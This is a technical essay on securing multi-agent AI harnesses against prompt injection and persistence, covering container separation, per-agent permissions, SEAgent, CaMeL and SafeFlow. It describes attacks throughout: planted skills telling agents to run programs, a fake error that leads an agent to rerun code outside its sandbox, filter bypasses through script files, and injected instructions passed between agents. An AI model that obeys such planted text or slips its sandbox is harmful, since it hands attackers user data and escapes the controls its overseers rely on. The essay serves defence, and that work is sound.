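Rebuilding the worker container for every job should evict an attacker, unless the attacker has changed something that outlives the container. Pasquini and colleagues call such a change "hard persistence" if it is to code or settings, and "soft persistence" if it is to text that a model will read in a later session.

Altered code takes effect whenever the program runs, as with RedAmon's shared source folder. Hard persistence is therefore more dependable for the attacker, but it is also easier to prevent. If nothing in the worker container can write to code or settings outside it, rebuilding the container removes whatever the attacker left.

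Soft persistence depends on how a model responds to text the attacker has planted. RedAmon's service for adding skills accepts the internal key that the worker container holds, so an attacker with that key can add a skill under any user's name. The skill is stored in a database, so rebuilding every container would not remove it. The platform shows the skill's description to a model with every request that user makes. If the model matches the skill to the request, the skill's full text, up to 50 kilobytes, goes into the agent's system prompt. That text might include an instruction to fetch and run a program, and if the agent followed it, the attacker would gain control of the rebuilt worker container as well.

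In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how readily agents absorb planted text. They put false claims into the memory of agents built with the LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw frameworks. The agents repeated the claims in 67–93% of answers when the claims were in the current conversation, and in 45–49% when they were in a long-term store that the agents searched.

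The second result is hard to interpret because the agents answered only 24–33% of questions correctly in the clean comparison. They all ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model that is now very old. Repeating a false fact is also less serious than obeying a planted instruction. The experiment confirms that the route exists, but the rates for a current model could be quite different.

Pasquini and colleagues leave soft persistence unsolved. Agents add skills rarely enough for a person to approve each one, but they write to memory too often for that, and the researchers know of no automatic check that can reliably replace a person. They advise carrying as little memory as possible from one job to the next. The same risk exists outside security testing, including in the memory stores in Anthropic's Managed Agents.

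### A design that expects a hostile container

Pasquini and colleagues propose an architecture that does not try to protect the worker container, which they call "a fully sacrificial entity." They advise developers to treat everything in it as public. The harness keeps all keys and makes any request that needs one, much as Anthropic's proxy does.

The harness and the worker container run on separate networks, with only the connections they need between them. In their view, the safest default is to give the harness its own container, so that an attacker who reaches it still faces another barrier. The user's interface has to log in to the harness with a secret that never enters the worker container. Either the network separation or the login requirement would have stopped the attack on AIRecon, since the attacker's code could not have connected to the control service in the first case or logged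 in to it in the second.

The two sides share no folders. A shared folder is risky because someone could later undo the separation by putting the wrong file in it, and because nobody sees what the worker's programs write there. When the agents finish a report, the model calls a tool that copies one named file into an isolated folder on the harness's side. Because all files take this route, a developer can add an automatic inspection or a person's approval there.

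The harness sends commands to the container and receives their output as text. It must treat that text as potentially hostile, which mainly means never inserting it into another command or a database query. STRIX has a subtler problem because it marks the beginning and end of each tool result with its own text labels. If the output contains the closing label, whatever follows can look like a message from the user. The structured formats that model providers offer for tool results are safer.

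The harness should run almost no tools itself. Even a simple tool for saving a report can be dangerous if the model chooses the file name and the harness doesn't check it, because a manipulated model could overwrite one of the harness's own settings files. Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing file in the same way, when a user gave that file's name as the place to write debugging output.

All traffic leaving the worker container goes through an egress proxy, which can block it. The harness stores the proxy's rules, so code in the worker container cannot change or bypass them. This is the main replacement for the checks that failed in RedAmon. Pasquini and Bazyli add that the model should never decide when a policy applies. They describe a program that detects Claude Code's sandbox and prints a false error blaming the sandbox. The agent then reruns the program outside the sandbox.

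Some tools need more rights than others. A port scanner, which finds out what services a machine offers, has to build unusual network packets, and an ordinary container isn't allowed to do that. In the proposed design, the scanner runs in a separate container that has this right, and agents can use it only through a narrow interface that accepts common settings but doesn't allow custom scripts. The interface must actually limit what callers can do, which RedAmon's scanning service failed to ensure. It let callers choose where the service fetched its settings, and those settings included which container image to start.

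The paper doesn't report a test of the finished design, but experiments by Lazer and colleagues support its emphasis on the channels. In one, a component that wasn't allowed to create files decoded a hidden instruction, and the framework automatically passed the result to one that was. The second component created the attacker's file in three of the four frameworks, and created it under the wrong name in the fourth. In another experiment, a planner without a shell passed an attacker's request to an executor that had one, and only a filter at the point of execution stopped the command. In both cases the developers had separated the components' rights, but nothing checked what passed between them.

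A harder problem is that the model has to read the worker container's output. The harness can refuse to execute that output and can limit what any tool call can do, but it can't stop the output from influencing which permitted command the model issues next.

### Whether the result applies to ordinary agents

These numbers may not apply elsewhere. Security-testing tools need unusual rights, and every tool ran its commands with full administrative rights in their environment. The agents' work also involves finding suspicious programs and trying them out, which few office assistants do. The authors work for a company in the field and so have a professional interest in the problem being serious, but they list the exact version of each tool so that others can check their findings.

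The argument for generalizing is that the failures came from the architecture. Checking commands in one place and running them in another leaves a gap in any agent, whatever its task. Files, networks and keys are shared between the two places for convenience, and Anthropic notes that many other harnesses still run in the same container as the files they work on.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) provides an independent check. It describes two tests from 2025 on proprietary products with no special connection to security. The first product was an assistant that suggests fixes for bugs reported on GitHub. It could run only commands on an approved list, with certain options banned. The testers found that some approved programs have obscure features that start other programs, and that the developers had banned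 one such option but missed an equivalent one.

A stranger could exploit this by filing a bug report with hidden instructions. A developer still had to tag the report before the assistant would act on it, but GitHub's formatting can hide text from human readers while the assistant reads the raw version. Once the testers controlled the container, they found that it could connect to any outside server and access storage with copies of other repositories. The company's monitoring didn't flag their activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

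The second product let customers build chatbots that could run any Python code, so its attacker is a customer with permission to run code rather than a stranger on the web. The container's condition is still relevant because it had unrestricted outgoing network access and held leftover certificates and internal addresses. Its storage also persisted, so one customer might have found files from another's session.

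Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It usually runs with the full permissions of the user who installed it, and its main session has no sandbox by default. OpenClaw can therefore change its own code and settings, so an injected instruction could in theory make it switch off its own protections. PentestGPT has much the same weakness because its settings file is writable.

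Coding agents can also run a stranger's code without being persuaded to, because installing a software package often runs some of the package's code. Zhu and colleagues used this in their network tests, where a required installation or check could automatically contact the attacker. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that a coding agent's worker container is hostile. That assumption is more pessimistic for the sales-proposal team, because none of its tasks requires running downloaded programs. Its agents could still run them, however, because they have a shell unless the developer removes it.

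The audit failures caused by special network rights probably apply least to other systems. Accessible keys, writable settings and open outgoing connections all turned up in ordinary products.

### What separation costs

The delay added by this separation is small compared with the time agents spend waiting for a model. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) measured the delay for a particularly strict version. They put the program that holds the credentials and enforces file and network rules in one virtual machine, and the agent with its tools and sub-agents in another. Processor hardware protects each machine from the other and from the host. They compared this setup with running everything in a single virtual machine, on twelve tasks with six runs each.

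With separation, the average task took 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, about 7% longer. Time spent on local work, such as shell commands and file access, rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but model calls accounted for more than 70% of the total time. Large transfers between the two machines slowed the most, with throughput 51–70% lower. The 7% figure is approximate because agents take a different number of steps each time, and disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with separation. The researchers also used a development board that imitates upcoming processor features, and expect the real hardware to perform better.

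In this design, the program that runs the agent's loop stays with the agent, and only the program that enforces the rules moves out. Pasquini and colleagues divide the system differently, but for the same reason, which is that the keys and the rules have to be where the attacker's code can't reach them. Where the loop runs matters less if the loop holds neither.

Separation can even save time, as it did for Anthropic. The larger drawback is that agents lose abilities. When Zhu and colleagues isolated agents from the network, 161 of the 162 additional failures were on requirements that involved the network, while results on local code barely changed. An egress proxy that allows connections to the few hosts a task needs should restore much of what was lost, but somebody has to compile the list of hosts and keep it up to date.

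Developers often leave that kind of work to the user. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding harnesses and confirmed 205 implementations out of a possible 400. In 109 of the 205, the user has to switch the mechanism on.

A more basic difficulty is that this separation doesn't protect the agents in the worker container from one another. Pasquini and colleagues see little need for detailed file restrictions inside the container, because it is temporary and holds nothing sensitive. That is plausible for a security test, where the most likely attacker owns the machine under test and already knows what is on it. But the sales-proposal team's container holds the sensitive pricing sheet, and the developer can't move it out while the pricing modeler needs to read it. The egress proxy might stop a compromised researcher from sending the sheet out directly, but it can't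 stop the researcher from altering a case study.

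## The case for giving each agent its own enforced permissions

Advocates of per-agent boundaries see the web researcher's ability to alter a case study as a clear failure of least privilege. Its task never required write access to that file, so a program outside the model should have blocked the write.

Giving each agent its own enforced permissions treats it as a separate party, even though all the agents work for one user. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue that a harness should keep enforcing its rules after someone tricks the model, much as an operating system does after someone tricks a user into installing malicious software. Supporters of a single boundary also cite operating systems, since a person's own programs usually share one account. But phones have moved away from that arrangement. On Android and iOS, each app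 declares the access it requests, and a weather app can't read a user's email merely because the same person installed the email app.

The available mechanisms differ mainly in which program does the refusing, and that determines what an attacker can get past.

### Instructions and tool lists

A sentence in the agent's system prompt is the easiest limit to add but also the weakest, because it works only if the model follows it. Anthropic suggests telling an orchestrator to describe a workflow's phases and wait for a go-ahead before starting it, but notes that the platform has no such approval step, "so nothing enforces this". Pirch and colleagues found the same weakness in OpenClaw and similar assistants, which keep their security guidance in text files. The harness copies these files into the model's context, where later text can override them. A skill is also just a description rather than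 a fixed procedure, and the model decides at run time which tools to call.

Tool lists are firmer because a program applies them, and they give the sales-proposal team a surprising amount of protection. The researcher needs only web search and web fetch, which on Managed Agents run on Anthropic's servers. If the developer turns off its other six built-in tools, a compromised researcher can't open the pricing sheet or alter a case study, because it has no tool that touches the container. The picker and the pricing modeler can work with only the tools for reading and searching files. Setting these limits takes a few lines of configuration.

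A tool list can't distinguish between uses of the same tool, so the picker's reading tool can open the pricing rules as well as the case studies. A tool server can apply finer rules. In *WeaveMX* (Lukasiewycz, 2026), the author of a workflow declares which files each agent takes in and which it produces, and a server checks those declarations before the agent starts and after it finishes. An agent that also had an unrestricted shell would presumably need a further limit.

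The shell is the main difficulty for coding teams, since most of their agents need one. In Claude Code, a developer can give a sub-agent a list of permitted tools, a list of forbidden ones, or both. But according to Anthropic, forbidding a single shell command this way, such as the one that publishes code, takes away that sub-agent's access to the whole shell. A rule against only that command has to go in the session's settings, where it applies to every agent. To restrict one command for one agent, the developer writes a hook, a small script that runs before each tool call and can block it. Anthropic's example is a hook that lets a sub-agent read a database but not change it. The script checks the text of the shell command, so it probably has the same weakness that Pasquini and colleagues found in such checks, which an agent got around by writing the forbidden command into a file and running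 the file.

Other settings can also give a sub-agent more access than its tool list suggests. If a developer gives a Claude Code sub-agent persistent memory, Claude Code turns on the tools for reading, writing and editing files so the sub-agent can maintain that memory. If a developer lets a sub-agent start others, Claude Code ignores any list of which kinds it may start. A restricted sub-agent might therefore be able to delegate to a less restricted one, much as Tymshare's customer used the compiler.

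### Approval rules

A harness can pause a call for a person's approval instead of refusing it outright. This handles cases that no rule covers, and the person can consider the job's purpose. But the person sees only the proposed call. If the call runs a long script, the approval covers everything the script does.

In a team of agents, approving one agent's request can give other agents the same permission. When a Claude Code sub-agent working in the background needs permission, the request appears in the user's main session with the sub-agent's name. The user can approve that one call or give a longer-lasting answer, such as for the rest of the session. A lasting answer applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. Someone who allows a test-running sub-agent to use a command may therefore also allow a sub-agent that reads strangers' web pages to use it.

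A system also can't let agents approve each other's requests. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which full Claude Code sessions work as teammates under a lead. Permission requests go to the user, and a teammate can't answer them. When one teammate messages another, Claude Code tells the recipient that the message did not come from the user. In auto mode, a classifier handles many approvals in the user's place, and it treats a teammate's claim that the user has agreed as untrusted input.

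A teammate that starts in planning mode, where it can read but not edit, sends its finished plan to the lead. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, but a user might easily believe that some agent had reviewed the plan.

### What sub-agents inherit in current products

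Most developers will never write a complete set of rights for each agent, so the defaults matter a lot. Most current products start each sub-agent with its parent's rights and let the developer remove some.

| Kind of agent | Starts with | When a stricter setting fails to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents, defined beforehand | The tools and MCP servers in its own definition | The orchestrator still uses an older version of the definition |
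| Managed Agents, inline | The orchestrator's tools, MCP servers and skills | Always, because it has no definition to hold one |
| Claude Code sub-agent | Most of the main conversation's tools, and its permission mode | The main conversation is in one of three permissive modes |
| Claude Code teammate | The lead's permission mode, with one exception | The developer can't set a mode for one teammate until after it starts |
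| Codex sub-agent | The parent's sandbox policy and MCP servers | The user has changed the sandbox or approval settings during the session |

Inline agents are the obvious gap in Managed Agents. Subagents and workflows have separate settings for them, so a developer who wants only predefined agents must turn inline agents off in both. Each setting must then list at least one predefined agent, or the platform rejects the request. An update that sends an empty value for either setting restores its defaults, which include inline agents, so a developer can easily turn them back on by accident.

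An orchestrator's definition also fixes the version of each sub-agent it lists. If the developer later removes a tool from the researcher, the orchestrator keeps using the old researcher until someone updates the orchestrator too. Fixing versions makes sense for reliability, but it delays changes that a developer makes after discovering a problem.

In Claude Code, a developer can choose a permission mode for a sub-agent, but the choice is ignored when the main conversation is in a mode that accepts edits automatically, skips permission checks, or leaves approvals to a classifier. The sub-agent's tool list still applies. Codex has a similar rule that also covers the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, when Codex starts a sub-agent, it reapplies any sandbox and approval choices the user has made during the session, even if the sub-agent's own file sets something different.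 A user who loosens the sandbox for one task may also loosen it for a code reviewer that a colleague had marked as read-only.

This is a reasonable choice if the user is the final authority and the agents are merely the user's tools, but a poor one if each agent is a separate party, because the reviewer's limit was meant to restrain the reviewer regardless of what the user wanted to do personally. An organization can reduce this problem by setting central requirements. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows only the read-only sandbox and the one that permits writing in the workspace, which presumably prevents employees from running Codex without a sandbox.

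### File rules that the operating system enforces

The operating system receives every request to open a file, whichever program makes it, so a command hidden in a script faces the same permission check as one the agent issued directly. OpenAI notes that the Codex sandbox covers the programs an agent starts, such as package managers and test runners, as well as Codex's own file tools. It also leaves network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

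Several mechanisms can enforce separate permissions for each agent. The oldest is the user account. If the picker's commands run under one account and the researcher's under another, the kernel can block the researcher from changing the picker's files. Programs that access a folder through a read-only mount can't change it. Landlock, part of the Linux kernel since 2021, lets an ordinary program permanently give up access to files for itself and everything it starts. Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, starts a program with its own restricted view of the filesystem. Seatbelt is the equivalent control built into macOS. Anthropic's Claude Code sandbox uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt.

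To give two agents different rights, the harness has to start their commands under different accounts or different sandbox settings. Otherwise their requests look identical to the kernel, which applies the same permissions to both. Codex supports separate settings. In one of OpenAI's examples, a team of agents debugs a web interface, and the agent that maps the code is read-only while another may write to the workspace. Managed Agents has no such setting because its agents share one sandbox.

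Pirch and colleagues provide some evidence of how much these controls help. They ran sixteen attacks against four open-source assistants: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Five of the attacks tried to cross from the agent's tools to protected resources, for example by overwriting the agent's code or stealing its credentials. A kernel monitor recorded whether each one succeeded. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. Nanobot, with its sandbox turned on, blocked all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four, but small mistakes let the attacker change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt.

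The sandboxes did nothing about paths that the developers hadn't covered. In all four systems, one user of an assistant could read another user's data. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts, a harsh standard but a fair one for security. The tests mostly used one open-weight model, and a repeat on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5 gave broadly the same results. The tests show that operating-system rules hold where someone has applied them, but none involved a team of agents, so they don't show that per-agent rules are practical.

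The kernel can confine the picker to its own output folder, but it cannot check whether the report there recommends the right case studies. Path rules also have a well-known weakness in symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. Anthropic warns that a program must follow such links before it checks a path, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it.

### One container per agent

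A separate container gives an agent its own files, processes and, if the designer wishes, network rules. This is the strongest way to separate them, and three agents in Perot and Chen's system work this way. hyperhive's *Security model* documents a larger arrangement of the same kind, in which each agent has its own container, user account and access tokens, and can't see another agent's container or private folder.

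An agent can do almost anything within its container, including running commands as the administrator and reading its own tokens. The developers concentrated on limiting what an agent can reach rather than hiding its credentials from it, and they recommend asking how much damage it could do with everything it can reach. An agent's token for the team's code-hosting service works only for that agent's account, and the service blocks an agent from merging its own changes, so a human operator has to merge them.

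Creating and destroying containers requires administrator rights on the host, and a controlling program that held those rights would be a valuable target. In hyperhive, a separate helper holds them. It accepts only a fixed set of operations and checks every container name against a list. The controlling program runs under an ordinary account and has to send its requests to the helper. OpenSSH divides its rights in much the same way.

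None of this stops an agent from misusing rights it legitimately has. If an agent with access to a live database follows malicious instructions planted in a web page and deletes the database, the container won't prevent it. hyperhive's documentation states that "there is no sandbox between an agent and the tools you handed it". Messages between containers carry the same risk, because one agent can persuade another to misuse its rights.

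In IsolateGPT, a central model plans the work and each tool runs in its own compartment with a separate model. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* by planting instructions in a document database that the system searched. The attack succeeded in 3–6% of cases when a compartment received the poisoned text, and in 43–55% when the central model received it. Isolating the compartments did little to protect the central model, and an orchestrator whose sub-agents each have their own container is in much the same position.

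On tasks that needed two tools, IsolateGPT got 37% of the tool calls right, against 79% for an unprotected agent, and took about three times as long. Much of that gap probably comes from its particular design, which flagged 18% of those harmless tasks as attacks. The results show that a system can isolate its parts so thoroughly that they stop working well together, but they don't measure the overhead of containers.

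### Mandatory access control and SEAgent

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, which checks both which agent made a request and the route the request took to reach a tool. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy determines who may do what, and the programs it governs can't change that policy. On most computers, by contrast, a file's owner sets its permissions. They modeled SEAgent's rules on SELinux, a security extension for Linux.

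To define what they want to prevent, the researchers first model a system of users, agents, tools and document databases. An agent receives responses, such as a user's request, a tool's result or a retrieved document. It uses these and its existing context to produce a reply and a set of invocations, each of which calls a tool or messages another agent. A round starts with the user's request and ends when no agent has produced a new invocation.

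For a user's request *q*, let *T(q)* be the smallest set of invocations that would fulfill it. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it makes an invocation *τ* that is not in *T(q)*. The definition covers a call's arguments, so sending a required email to the wrong person counts as escalation. It also covers messages, so an agent that asks another agent to unlock a door when the request doesn't require it has already escalated, even if it has no access to the lock itself.

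Nobody can work out *T(q)* in advance for a real request, so SEAgent approximates it with labels and rules. A developer labels each tool by what it acts on (something local, external or physical), whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. Two more labels record whether the tool's output is trusted or unfiltered, and whether it contains personal information. Databases get only these two labels, and agents get only the trust label. During a round, SEAgent builds a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Each rule specifies a path through that graph, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

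One rule denies any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool whose sensitivity is not low, however many steps the path takes. Ji and colleagues describe how this rule blocks an attack on a home assistant. The user installed a web-browsing agent from an outside source, and the agent's hidden system prompt tells it to get the front door unlocked before every search. A separate agent controls the lock.

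1. The user asks the browsing agent to look something up. SEAgent draws an arrow from the user to that agent, which it has labeled unfiltered because nobody has verified its source.
2. The browsing agent sends the other agents a message asking for help unlocking the front door. SEAgent adds an arrow to the lock agent.
3. The lock agent, which is honest and has the right to operate the lock, calls the unlocking tool. SEAgent holds the call and compares the new path with its rules.
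4. The path runs from an unfiltered agent, through the lock agent, to a highly sensitive tool. The rule matches, so SEAgent refuses the call and warns the user.

A tool list would have allowed this call, since the lock agent is supposed to have that tool. SEAgent blocks it because of where the request came from. If the browsing agent were trustworthy but had been misled by a web page, this rule wouldn't match, but another should, the one that denies paths from an external tool with unfiltered output to any tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

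AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents handle everyday jobs such as banking and travel while reading planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT and 0% against SEAgent. On a second benchmark, attacks succeeded 7% to 80% of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the kind of attack, and never against SEAgent. Both benchmarks use single agents, so the evidence for attacks that pass between agents is the front-door case.

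Enforcing permissions appears to reduce completed work only slightly. On tasks from a third benchmark, SEAgent's share of correct tool calls ranged from 8 percentage points below the unprotected agent's to 4 points above it, depending on how many tools the task needed. In a version of the test with the component that carries information from one round to the next switched on, SEAgent averaged 68.3% and the unprotected agent 73.0%. In a test with several agents, the researchers turned the rules off because a model was simulating the tools. SEAgent did as well as an unprotected team or better, but that result doesn't show how the rules would affect a team's work.

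The result of zero may also not hold in ordinary use. SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, which is the reverse of least privilege. Its results also depend on correct labels. SEAgent's only two false alarms involved Wikipedia, which was labeled unfiltered, so an agent that had looked something up there could not make an appointment or record health data. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would end the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would make the site easier for attackers to use.

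The sales-proposal team would run into this conflict immediately, because its job is to turn what the researcher finds on the web into a document. SEAgent blocks that job if writing the proposal is classed as moderately sensitive. If it is classed as low-sensitivity, an injected sentence can reach the proposal along with the research. SEAgent's graph also has no nodes for individual files, which matters when agents pass work through a shared folder.

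### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control makes finer distinctions by labeling data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes ordinary access control as a gate that allows or refuses an agent's request for a tool. Information-flow control tracks information after it has passed the gate. Each item has a label recording its origin, anything computed from it receives the same label, and a program checks the labels before a consequential action. If a rule blocked anything derived from the pricing sheet from going to an outside server, an agent could read the sheet and use the web in the same job.

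Language models make this hard because they mix everything in their context. After a model reads one web page, nobody can tell which parts of its output the page influenced, so a cautious system has to label all of it as web content. Soon everything in the job has that label, and the rules block ordinary work.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, avoids this by using two models, an idea from Willison. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps and the tool calls. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, keeps the labels, and checks any policies before each call. The privileged model works with a variable that will contain the web page's contents and never reads the page itself, so an instruction on the page can't add a step to the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports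 that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks.

The protection covers which steps happen, but an attacker may still be able to change the data those steps use. Ji and colleagues asked a home assistant running CaMeL to give the owner's daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. The plan was correct, but the attacker had added text to the message that substituted a different ID, so the assistant gave the wrong person access. CaMeL can enforce policies on the data in a tool call that are meant to stop this kind of attack, but somebody has to write them. Here, the policy would need to distinguish the daughter's ID from a stranger's when both arrive in the same message.

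Microsoft's FIDES also tracks labels on data, but its secrecy guarantee doesn't cover information leaked through an agent's choices. For example, an agent might read the confidential discount rate, then request one web page if the rate is above 20% and another if it is below. Neither request contains anything from the pricing sheet, but whoever runs the website learns whether the rate is above or below 20%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out this gap and notes that an attacker can make such leaks efficient.

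These systems were first designed for a single agent, and protecting each agent in a team separately does not protect the team. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends notifications. They asked the team to message a colleague on Slack with a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outsider.

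The database agent and the orchestrator both handled the planted text as data, so their programs did not change. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the sentence asking the notification agent to pass it on to Julie. The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as if it came from a trusted user and added an email to the outsider. Every agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label was lost when the orchestrator sent the text to the notification agent. The researchers argue that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any such team with a tool that returns untrusted data.

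Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a separate data package that keeps its labels. The receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instruction. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent individually therefore stopped almost every attack in the benchmark, but an attacker who knew about the gap would target it, and the applicant example shows that such an attack works. Agents complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as modest for the strongest of the five models they tested and say it shrinks as models become more capable.

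That trend makes sense, because the privileged model has to write a program for handling material it will never see. This seems feasible for the sales-proposal team, since the steps are the same whatever the researcher finds. It would be much harder for a team investigating a software fault, where each step depends on what the last one revealed. The program can include branches for cases the model anticipates, but it can't add a new step in response to an untrusted log.

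*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a looser rule that might suit such work better. A sub-agent may use tools freely until it reads untrusted data, after which it is restricted. Its output is then labeled, and the privileged agent becomes restricted too if it reads that output. A debugging sub-agent could run commands on the company's own code, but would lose access to dangerous commands after opening a stranger's bug report.

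*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures for how much such controls reduce the useful work a team of agents completes. Its system labels the user's request and tracks the labels through every message and tool call. It delays irreversible actions, such as sending data out or deleting files, until it has checked the whole chain. Across four benchmarks, it reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The share of harmless tasks completed fell by 4 to 5 percentage points on each benchmark, including a drop from 96.5% to 92.4% on one of them.

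SafeFlow lets far more attacks through than CaMeL, probably in part because a model assigns its labels. A deterministic program applies the rules, but it relies on those labels. Between 19% and 32% of attacks on SafeFlow succeeded when disguised with standard jailbreaking methods. The comparison with CaMeL isn't exact, since many of SafeFlow's test cases are harmful requests from the user, which CaMeL would treat as trusted.

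Even perfect labels would block some useful work. A coding agent often has to follow installation instructions from somebody else's website, which these systems are designed to prevent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from a verified maintainer could justify a looser label. It recommends adding information-flow control to ordinary limits on tools and files, which seems right, because the researcher in the sales-proposal team doesn't need an elaborate label on the pricing sheet if it can't open the sheet.

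### Whether anyone will maintain the rules

Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and the results from Claude Code's permission prompts are discouraging. Users approved about 93% of them. Most of the requests may well have been harmless, but users paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. The experienced users relied more on interrupting the agent when it went wrong, which is harder with several agents. Pirch and colleagues expect people to give agents overly broad permissions, as they have with phone apps.

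A fixed rule requires fewer decisions from people than a prompt does, which is why Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. This supports using a program to enforce permissions rather than relying on a tired person. It is weaker support for giving each agent separate rules, because the reduction didn't depend on them.

Separate rules also create more chances for unnoticed mistakes. Claude Code ignores any field it doesn't recognize in a sub-agent's definition and reports the error only in a debugging log. If a developer misspells the name of the field that lists forbidden tools, the sub-agent works normally but can still use all of those tools. The definitions are text files, often in the project folder, and Claude Code applies changes to them within seconds. An agent that can write to that folder might expand another agent's permissions, unless another rule protects the file.

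Designers have found ways to reduce the work. SEAgent's rules refer to labels rather than particular tools, so Ji and colleagues needed only four rules for two benchmarks with 154 tools between them. They still had to label every tool, with a model proposing labels and a person correcting them. Claude Code's built-in sub-agent for exploring code can't write or edit files, and users don't have to configure that limit. In WeaveMX, the workflow description includes the list of files an agent may use, so the workflow's author would write most of that list anyway.

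Another model can also handle the approvals, but this brings back some of the uncertainty that enforced rules are meant to remove. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of the cases in which the agent goes further than it should, which means it misses about one in six.

How much upkeep the rules need depends mostly on how often the team changes. The sales-proposal team needs four tool lists, and the developer can leave them alone until an agent's task changes. The rules are much harder to maintain when an orchestrator creates sub-agents as it works, because nobody could have written rules for those agents in advance.

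## Whether limits on one agent hold when files are shared

An agent can stay within all its limits and still cause an action it isn't permitted to take, by writing a file that a more privileged agent or program later acts on. So to tell whether a limit works, a designer has to know which agents and programs will use the files the limited agent can write, and what they can do.

### How to calculate effective authority

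An agent's effective authority includes whatever it can bring about through others. A designer can work out the part that depends on files by starting with the agent's direct rights, which are the files, tools, credentials and network access it can use itself. The designer then finds every file those rights let the agent write, and adds the rights of every agent or program that will run one of those files or follow instructions in it. The added rights may make more files writable, so the designer repeats this step until nothing changes.

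In symbols, let *D(x)* be the direct rights of a party *x*, let *W(S)* be the files that someone with rights *S* can write, and let *U(f)* be the parties that will run or obey file *f*. Then for an agent *a*:

*E₀(a) = D(a)*

*Eₖ₊₁(a) = Eₖ(a) ∪ ⋃ D(x)*, taken over every *x* in *U(f)* and every *f* in *W(Eₖ(a))*

The agent's effective authority is the first *Eₖ(a)* that another round leaves unchanged. Each earlier round adds the rights of at least one new party, so a system with *n* agents and programs needs at most *n* rounds.

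Suppose a documentation agent can write anywhere in a code repository but has no credentials or network access. A test program runs the repository's tests and can write to the folder of finished builds. A deployment program installs whatever is in that folder on the company's live servers, using a key that only it holds. The documentation agent can change a test, so in the first round it gains the test program's rights. Those rights include changing a build, so in the second round it gains the use of the deployment key. It can then control the live servers, even though its tool list hasn't changed.

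A settings file can change the rights of the program that reads it, so for such a file *D(x)* has to be the rights *x* would have under the most permissive settings the file could contain.

An attacker's gain from a file is certain if a program runs the file or applies it as settings, because the program follows the file's contents. If a language model reads the file, the gain depends on whether the model follows them. It therefore makes sense to do the calculation twice, first counting only the files that programs run or apply, to find what an attacker will get, and then adding the files that models read, to find what an attacker might get.

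Current models resist most planted instructions, but a shared file gives an attacker another chance with each agent that reads it. Anthropic reports a 0.1% chance that Claude Opus 4.7 obeys such an instruction. At that rate, if 25 agents each read the same poisoned file once and responded independently, the chance that at least one obeyed would be 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. The real figure is probably lower, because copies of one model tend to react alike to the same text.

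It also matters how a harness presents a file to the model. *When Context Gets Root* (Vaughan, 2026) describes research by He and colleagues on harnesses that present text with more authority than its source had. Text from a tool can end up in a message that seems to come from the user, or in a sub-agent's system prompt, because the harness passes it on without a record of its origin. The same sentence is presumably more dangerous in a file the harness loads as project instructions than in a case study.

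### The sales-proposal team as published

Nowicki writes that the pricing modeler "can't pull a competitor's list price off the web" because it has only the rules file. The published code does not enforce this limit. It gives the pricing modeler and the case-study picker all eight built-in tools, including the shell and both web tools. The code lists web search and web fetch for the researcher, but listing a tool does not disable the others.

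Anthropic's documentation confirms that a developer who wants only some of the eight tools has to set the default to off and then enable those. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* reproduces the platform's reply to a request much like Nowicki's, and the reply shows every tool enabled. A developer can easily make this mistake, because a list of two tools appears to permit only those two.

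Disabling the web tools would not have kept the pricing modeler off the web either. The team's environment has unrestricted networking, and Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* lists two download programs and a browser among the preinstalled software. An agent with a shell can use any of them.

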